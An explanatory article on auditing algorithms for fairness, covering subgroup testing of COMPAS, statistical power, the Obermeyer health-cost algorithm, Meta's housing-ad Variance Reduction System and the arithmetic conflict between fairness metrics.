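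Cherian and Candès tried both on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the US on their risk of reoffending, with data on 6,781 people. Earlier work had focused on the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Cherian and Candès searched about fifty subgroups, defined by combinations of race, sex and age, for false positive rates at least five percentage points above average. They limited the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%. They flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, and among Black defendants they traced the disparity to the younger ones. A comparison by race alone would have missed the young defendants of other races.

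Cherian and Candès flagged different groups when they measured precision, the share of defendants rated high-risk by COMPAS who reoffended. They certified that precision was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, so by this measure COMPAS was not overstating Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants' risk. But they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for precision at least five points below average, which means a high-risk label was more often wrong for these women.

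### What a wider search costs

Searching more subgroups makes disparities harder to detect, because each comparison includes fewer people and must meet a stricter standard of evidence. Suppose the true selection rates for two groups are 50% and 40%, and each group has 400 applicants. An auditor could run one z-test on all 800 applicants, or split each group into equal parts by age, sex or location and test each part separately.

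| Number of comparisons | Applicants per group in each | Power of each test, no correction | Power of each test, Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 100 | 29% | 14% |
| 16 | 25 | 10% | 1% |

Most of the loss comes from the smaller samples. Even without correction, a test on 25 people per group would miss this disparity nine times out of ten.

The table is based on an equal gap in every part, which is the worst case for splitting. Splitting helps if the gap is concentrated in one place. If three of the four parts have no disparity and the fourth has rates of 50% and 30%, the pooled gap is only five points, and the single large test would detect it about 29% of the time. A test on the fourth part alone would detect its 20-point gap about 65% of the time, even after the Bonferroni correction. Whether to pool or split therefore depends on what kind of disparity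 the auditor expects, and doing both makes sense if the correction counts every test.

Simulations by Cherian and Candès suggest that certifying subgroups can take a lot of data. In one simulation, many overlapping subgroups truly met the required standard, but the method certified only 14.5% of them with 100 data points and 71% with 1,600. Under a stricter standard, the figures were 3.6% and 57%. The lack of a certificate is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The guarantees also hold only approximately in small samples. In the same setting, bounds that should all have been correct in 90% of trials were all correct in only 81% to 84% of trials with 100 or 200 data points.

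Under Cherian and Candès's framework, a small sample makes a certificate harder to get. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) follows that framework but describes certification as a test of whether the gap is exactly zero, which a model passes if its confidence interval contains zero. Small samples produce wide intervals, which usually contain zero, so an organisation could make its model easier to certify by collecting less data. A certificate should require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance.

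No correction makes up for having very few people in a group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) therefore favours confidence intervals over single estimates, because they show how uncertain a result is. In Barcelona, 285 records belonged to people registered as non-binary or other. About ten of these records led to a place on a shortlist, compared with about 34 if the group had been shortlisted at the men's rate. Galdón-Clavell reports the difference as statistically significant but calls it indicative only. The audit does not report on combinations of attributes with too few people, a common practice that avoids false alarms but leaves the smallest groups unchecked.

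An auditor who does not know in advance where to look can divide the data in two, as Cherian and Candès suggest for very large collections of subgroups. The auditor can search one half freely for subgroups with suspicious gaps, then test only those few on the other half. The correction for multiple testing then has to cover a handful of tests instead of thousands, but each test has half as many people.

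## What can go wrong when selection rates are equal?

A model can select the same share of two groups while choosing well in one and badly in the other. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to an employer, and 500 in each group are qualified. The employer's model selects 300 from each group. In group A, 270 of the 300 are qualified. In group B, the model does no better than random selection, so only 150 of the 300 are qualified.

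| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 300/1,000 = 30% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | 270/500 = 54% | 150/500 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 30/500 = 6% | 150/500 = 30% |
| Precision | 270/300 = 90% | 150/300 = 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 and z is zero, so the system passes both usual checks. Yet a qualified applicant from group A is nearly twice as likely to be selected as a qualified applicant from group B. Checking subgroups might not reveal this disparity, because random selection gives every subgroup of group B the same expected selection rate of 30%.

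The employer could notice part of the problem later, when half of its new recruits from group B struggle, compared with one in ten from group A. It might then blame the applicants, even though the two groups are equally qualified and the model is at fault.

### The original objections

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, describes several ways in which a system could have demographic parity and still be "blatantly unfair" to individuals. A firm that dislikes a group can deliberately choose the group's weaker candidates, then cite their poor results as a reason not to bother with the group in future. The paper also mentions a milder version, in which firms facing audits of their interview numbers invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

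An organisation can select the wrong people from a group through ignorance as well as malice, even when selection rates are equal. Suppose the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the less talented into finance, and the reverse is true in another culture. An organisation that looks for talent among finance students can select equal shares from both cultures and still get the less talented students from one of them. Hiding group membership from the model doesn't prevent this mistake and may cause it, because studying finance is a sign of talent in only one of the cultures.

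An advertiser can also get around parity by choosing which people in each group see an ad. It might pick people from one group who are likely to want the product and people from another who almost certainly don't. Equal shares of both groups see the ad, but nearly everyone who responds comes from the first group.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard, which is to treat similar people similarly. It requires a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people, running from 0 for people who are identical for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are completely different. If *M*(*x*) is person *x*'s chance of selection, the rule is

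|*M*(*x*) − *M*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

so two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may have chances that differ by at most five percentage points. The employer in the example breaks this rule if its qualified applicants from both groups are close together, since their chances are 54% and 30%. Dwork and colleagues prove that the rule guarantees approximate parity only when the two groups have a similar mix of relevant traits. The hard part is agreeing on the distance, which they suggest a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply.

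Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) summarized the case against parity in two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, parity allows a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill intent if the training data include few people from one group. Second, parity can rule out perfect decisions. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan, a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would have an impact ratio of 0.67. To reach parity, it would have to refuse some of them or approve people who wouldn't repay.

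"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes equalised odds as an alternative, or a weaker standard called equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. A perfectly accurate model always meets both standards.

Hardt and colleagues compared these standards using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and worked out its most profitable lending rule under each standard.

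| Lending rule | What is equal across racial groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | Score required | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than other people who would not default. Under demographic parity they found it easier, so equal selection rates again came with unequal true positive rates. The profit figures depend on the simplified lender and the choice of outcome. At the common cut-off score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on any particular new loan.

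A system that satisfies equal opportunity can still show disparity on other measures, since the main fairness metrics generally cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ. Nor can any of them explain why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two hypothetical scores. One combines a person's financial record with an adjustment for group membership. The other uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and determines each person's chance of repaying. Most people would see the first as profiling and the second as much less suspect. But score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both cases, so every metric calculated from those three gives the same result. An auditor could tell the two scores apart only by knowing what the inputs mean and how they affect repayment.

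### When the recorded outcomes are biased

The best argument for demographic parity is that true positive rates are only as accurate as the records of who was qualified. Suppose two groups of 1,000 each include 500 people who do a job well. Managers give good ratings to all 500 in group A but to only 300 in group B. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly will select 500 people from group A and 300 from group B.

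In both groups, this model has a true positive rate and precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero when measured against the ratings. However, its true positive rate measured against actual ability is 100% for group A and 60% for group B. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, for an impact ratio of 0.6, so the simple parity check detects a problem that checks based on the ratings miss.

The argument relies on an assumption researchers call "we're all equal", which *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) identifies as the basis of statistical parity. It holds that the groups are alike in what matters for the decision, so a gap in their records must come from unequal opportunities or biased measurement. Dwork and colleagues describe a related defence of affirmative action, in which existing measures miss "potential that may be undeveloped because of unequal access to resources".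 On that view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest members of other groups, even if their records look weaker.

The biased records can't show whether the assumption is true. Enforcing parity also does little to find the people the managers overlooked. If the employer selects another 200 people from group B to match group A, it must choose them from the 700 with poor ratings, of whom 200 are able. A model trained on the ratings may be unable to distinguish those 200 from the rest, in which case about 57 of the extra people selected would be able. The true positive rate for group B would then rise from 60% to about 71%, but better records would raise it much more.

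### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Equal selection rates can be too low a standard when groups have different needs. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

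An auditor applying the four-fifths rule to selection rates would have wrongly suspected adverse impact against White patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the software flagged about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. The rate for White patients was 0.63 times the rate for Black patients.

The software also passed a more demanding check. It used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients' costs were $5,147 and White patients' costs were $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

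The hospital wanted to find patients who needed care, but when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal scores, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the automatic threshold they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses could be biased, since people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed conditions. The researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, and found that Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at the same scores.

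This happened because spending is an imperfect measure of sickness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that accurately predicted costs would underestimate Black patients' needs.

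To measure the disparity, the researchers ran a simulation. They compared the White patient just above the automatic threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure did not come from fixing the model, though it is easy to misread that way. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) mistakenly attributes it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change separately, by training three models on the hospital's data with different targets.

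| What the model predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The share stayed below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, information no model has in advance. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer comparing only overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which to choose.

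Human review corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random at each score level, and 26.9% if it had picked those predicted to have the most illnesses at each level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company kept the same inputs and training method but tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

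Later researchers have tried to catch such problems in the data, before anyone builds a model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, note that most earlier methods adjusted models or thresholds. They propose a metric called AEquity, which uses a learning curve to track how a model's performance changes as it receives more data. Routine checking of live systems seems less advanced. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is no agreed quantitative method for assessing whether deployed health models will produce biased results.

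Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits should cover the choice of target, including who chose it, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the underlying goal. An auditor who asked those questions about the health software would at least have had to discuss the difference between cost and need. But showing how much that difference mattered required measurements of illness, which an audit that only documents the choice would not supply.

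### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-off group does worse, which is called levelling down. The employer in the first example could equalise its true positive rates by picking at random from group A as well.

Qualified and unqualified applicants in both groups would then have the same 30% chance of selection, so the system would satisfy equalised odds. But 120 qualified people from group A would lose their places to unqualified ones, and nobody from group B would gain.

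In the credit data, the scores predicted default more accurately for White people than for other groups, but a lender bound by equalised odds could not use that extra accuracy. It had to classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group", as Hardt and colleagues put it. It also lent more cautiously than under equal opportunity, so people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

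Hardt and colleagues defend this cost because it gives lenders a reason to improve bad predictions for a minority. Without a fairness rule, the minority bears the harm from those predictions and can do nothing about it. The incentive works only if better data are available and the lender would rather pay for them than lend less.

Levelling down is a particular risk in advertising, where the number of people who see an ad isn't fixed. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, a platform could close the gap by reaching 500 of each or 390 of each. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite simulations in which fairness rules for ads led to levelling down unless another rule stopped total impressions from falling. They then tested whether levelling down occurs on Meta's platforms.

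### Meta's settlement over housing ads

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over its delivery of housing ads and settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta violated the Fair Housing Act by discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. It also dropped one of its audience tools for housing ads and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the department.

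Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) deals with skews in who sees an ad, which can arise even when the advertiser targets everyone. Each time Meta could show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction. An ad's value in the auction is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will click or take some other desired action, plus a score for the ad's quality. If Meta's models predict more clicks from one group, that group tends to see the ad more. VRS periodically checks who has seen a housing ad and adjusts the bids up or down to bring the ad's audience closer to a target.

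The target is based on the eligible audience, meaning people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. For each group *g*, the eligible ratio *E*(*g*) is the group's share of all ad impressions that this audience received over those 30 days. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The delivery ratio *D*(*g*) is the group's share of impressions for the ad in question. The settlement's measure is then

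variance = ½ × Σ |*E*(*g*) − *D*(*g*)|

Variance here is roughly the smallest share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the target, which differs from the usual statistical meaning. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Meta calculates it separately for sex and for race, and infers race from surnames and postcodes.

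The calculation applies to each ad, so opposite skews in different ads can't cancel out as they do in pooled hiring data. But the settlement sets coverage targets, which are minimum shares of housing ads that must have a variance of no more than 10% or 5%, so not every ad has to meet the standard. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the official reviewer, gives the results for May to August 2024.

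| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded all eight targets, and Guidehouse's own calculations matched the company's figures exactly. Guidehouse also examined possible weaknesses, including user samples that were too small, the noise Meta adds to protect privacy, and impressions the calculation leaves out. It concluded that none of these affected Meta's compliance.

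The exact match is less impressive than it looks because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Guidehouse had no individual records for the period, so it tested Meta's methods on artificial data. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs, so it had limited means of checking Meta's totals and could not see what the system cost advertisers.

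### What the targets leave out

The settlement's variance measure uses impressions, which can differ greatly from reach, the number of different people who see an ad. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for both sexes, and Meta shows an ad for a home once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero, meaning delivery is perfectly equal by the settlement's measure, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating variance from reach instead.

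The coverage targets also count all ads above the minimum size equally, whether they receive 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet the targets mainly with small ads. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used public data on nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, which together received 1.3 billion impressions. The target for race at the 10% limit allows 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to miss it. If the exceptions were the largest 19% of the political ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta has done this, and impressions may be distributed differently among housing ads. Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that meet the limits with the sizes of those that don't.

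### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues had no special access to Meta, so they bought ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which should switch VRS on, and once without the declaration. Hiding the nature of a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so the six ads they used were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They expected the hair product ad to go disproportionately to Black women and the golf ad to White men.

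The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex. Each had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people it reaches, but it reports their region. For the race tests, the researchers took Black voters from one set of regions and White voters from another, so the region of each impression indicated the viewer's race. Every ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours, receiving about 1,500 impressions on average. With six ads, two characteristics and three repetitions, there were 36 pairs.

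The two ads in a pair went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore have differed between them, although the repetitions make it less likely that chance explains the overall pattern. The comparison also assumes that declaring an ad as housing changes nothing else about how Meta delivers it.

VRS did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS.

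Meta doesn't disclose the eligible ratios, so these results depend on an estimate. Imana and colleagues used the average audience of the ads with VRS, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is somewhat circular, because ads with VRS will tend to be close to their own average. But they also looked at the voters Meta had matched to real accounts, of whom about 43% were Black and 45% were male, which supports the estimate.

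Along with the improvement, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. Most of that increase follows from the lower reach, since spending the same $20 to reach about 10% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. The tests were small and short, and VRS took a few hours to start working, so both figures could be different for a large campaign that runs for weeks.

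To look for levelling down, Imana and colleagues examined the six pairs for the hair product. In four of them, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching rise for the other. The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men, which did not change their conclusions. Six pairs for one ad can't show how common levelling down is, but they show that an ad can move closer to its variance target while reaching fewer people in every group.

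In a January 2023 statement quoted in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*, Meta also promised to extend VRS to job and credit ads over the coming year, although the settlement does not require it. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by declaring the hair product ad as a job or credit ad. Black users received 55–60% of the impressions, compared with 43–44% when the same ad was declared as housing and 60–65% with no declaration. The variance stayed above 10%, so the voluntary version changed ad delivery much less than the one with legal targets.

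### A cheaper alternative

Imana and colleagues also tested whether the loss of reach was unavoidable. They split the $20 budget of a single VRS campaign into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black people, more White people, more men and more women than VRS did, at a lower cost per person.

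This suggests that the extra cost comes from Meta's design, and that skew can be reduced without reaching fewer people. It doesn't establish that split budgets would satisfy the settlement, because the published comparison covers reach and cost, and the researchers caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. Splitting budgets also becomes unwieldy as the number of groups grows.

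Most advertisers couldn't split their budgets by race themselves, because they often don't know the race of their audience and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that relate to protected characteristics. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could do this for them, using the same inferred data as VRS. Meta would then be openly treating groups differently to reduce a disparity. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova argued in 2018 that this is more effective and easier to reason about than indirect methods.

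## Why can the main fairness metrics not all be equal at once?

When two groups have different base rates, a model with the same precision and the same true positive rate in both must have different false positive rates. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives one equation linking these four quantities.

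### Deriving the equation

Suppose a group has *N* members, and a share *p* of them have the outcome.

1. The model flags some of the *pN* people who have the outcome. That gives *pN* × (true positive rate) true positives.
2. If precision is 60%, then 40 of every 100 flagged people don't have the outcome, so there are 40/60 false positives for each true positive. In general there are (1 − precision)/precision.
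3. Multiplying these two results gives the number of false positives.
4. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the outcome gives the false positive rate.

*N* cancels, which leaves

false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true positive rate

The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of having the outcome. If precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, the odds are the only term on the right-hand side that can differ, so the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group.

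| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| Precision | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17.1% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |

The impact ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If everyone flagged is investigated for fraud, an innocent person from group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an innocent person from group B.

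Chouldechova lists three options, and each leaves the groups unequal on one metric. The organisation could keep precision at 60% and lower group A's false positive rate to 17.1%, but group A's true positive rate would then fall to 25.7%. It could keep precision and the true positive rate equal and accept the gap in false positive rates. Or it could give both groups a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, but precision for group B would then drop to 39%.

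### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's equation is about yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 70%, 70% have the outcome, and so on for every score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
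- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A model can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The proof takes a few lines. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome, so the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Write *y* for the average score of people who have the outcome and *x* for the average score of people who don't. Then

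*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and so *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

Suppose a risk score is calibrated in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and people who have the outcome average a score of 0.7 in both groups. The average score of people who don't have the outcome then equals the group's odds of the outcome multiplied by 0.3, which is 0.30 in the first group and 0.13 in the second. With different base rates, both averages can match across the groups only if prediction is perfect, so that everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

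Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee that a model meets them. A model that gives everyone the base rate as a score meets all three but is useless for telling people apart. The conditions are slightly easier to meet for yes-or-no decisions. A model that never produces a false positive has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses many people who have the outcome. Few real systems come close to that. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

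### Where demographic parity fits in

A group's selection rate combines its correct and incorrect selections:

selection rate = false positive rate + *p* × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Under equalised odds, the only term that can differ between groups is the base rate, *p*. The gap in selection rates is therefore the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate, in which case its decisions carry no information about the outcome.

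The four-fifths rule can penalise accuracy when base rates differ between groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a poor model with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% in both groups selects 50% of the first group and 46% of the second, for an impact ratio of 0.92. A much better model, with rates of 90% and 10%, selects 50% and 34%, for a ratio of 0.68. Both models satisfy equalised odds, but only the poor one meets the rule's minimum ratio of 0.8.

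When base rates differ, calibration rules out only some forms of statistical parity. Kleinberg and colleagues define parity for scores as equal average scores, which calibration does rule out. But an ordinary parity check compares the share of each group above a threshold, and those shares can match. Suppose half of group A scores 80% and half 20%, while half of group B scores 60% and half 0%. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the base rates are 50% and 30%, and a threshold of 50% selects half of each group. Precision is then 80% for group A and 60% for group B.

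### The COMPAS dispute

These results became well known because of an argument over the COMPAS risk scores for criminal defendants. *Machine Bias* by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, which the news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It opened with the case of an 18-year-old Black woman whom COMPAS rated high risk after she and a friend were arrested over a child's bicycle and scooter. A 41-year-old white man arrested for shoplifting got a low rating despite a conviction for armed robbery. Two years later, the man had reoffended and the woman had not.

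Two cases are weak evidence, but the reporters also had data on thousands of people. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They kept only people who were scored before trial and had two years of follow-up data. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters.

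| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% |
| Share rated higher risk | 2,174/3,696 = 58.8% | 854/2,454 = 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 1,369/1,901 = 72.0% | 505/966 = 52.3% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating from COMPAS. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

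Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. According to Chouldechova, the company argued that the right test was whether a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, and showed that it roughly did. Other researchers showed that the scores were well calibrated. The two sides also argued about overall accuracy. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended including people with less follow-up in one analysis, on the grounds that the method takes time into account.

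Both sides had correct numbers on the central point. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal precision must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at every cut-off where precision was equal, including the higher cut-off that some critics preferred.

The difference in base rates accounts for only part of the gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. In the equation, that ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher precision. If precision and true positive rates had been equal across the two groups, the ratio would still have been 1.63.

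Chouldechova calculates that, to close the gap in false positives while keeping precision equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Letting precision differ slightly gives far more flexibility in balancing the error rates, and Chouldechova suggests that this may be the best option in some cases. Unequal error rates matter because they can lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk rating leads to jail and a low one doesn't, Black defendants who would not reoffend are 1.9 times as likely to be jailed as white defendants who would not reoffend. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and charge explain only some of this gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before adjusting for these factors, and 1.72 times as high afterwards.

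ProPublica made an error when it built the two-year dataset, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that the overall reoffending rate should be 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The error inflates precision but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding stands. A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, every figure in the table could be misleading, including the base rates that make the conflict unavoidable.

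### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems rule out exact equality on several metrics at once, but improving one metric need not worsen another, though people often take the theorems to mean that it must. In the earlier example of 300 job applicants, the model worked better for group A than for group B. Suppose the employer gathers better data on group B, and the model becomes as good at telling that group's applicants apart as it already was for group A.

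| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Precision | 90% | 75% | 85.7% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 43.75% |

Every gap shrinks, and the impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.875. The theorems show only that the remaining gaps in precision and selection rates cannot close completely while the error rates stay equal. An organisation has to trade one metric against another only once it has run out of improvements like this one, and many organisations still have some left to make.

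Few organisations need exact equality either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. But that doesn't settle what is possible with a tolerance of, say, five percentage points. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) investigates that question.

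They derive a simple formula for the case where the metrics are accuracy, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate). If the tolerance is *γ* and the base rates differ by *d*, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that are compatible with the tolerance is

4*γ*/*d* − 4*γ*²/*d*²

as long as *d* is at least twice *γ*. With a tolerance of five points and base rates 20 points apart, the share is 75%. They could not find such a formula with precision in place of accuracy, so they had a computer count the possibilities on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. More accurate models have more room. A model with precision and a true positive rate of 90% in both groups, and base rates of 50% and 30%, has false positive rates of 10% and 4.3%, which is nearly within five points already.

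Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes, employment and similar outcomes. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and group, they looked for a way to select people that would keep the gaps in precision, false positive rate and false negative rate within the tolerance. They found one for all but three combinations. One of the three was a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. They did find one for commuting times by race, where the base rates differed even more but were closer to 50%.

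This is weaker evidence than it looks because the search used the true outcomes, which no model has when it makes a decision. It shows that a suitable set of people exists, and that a lookup table could select them, but not that anyone could train a model to find them. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such models is the next step.

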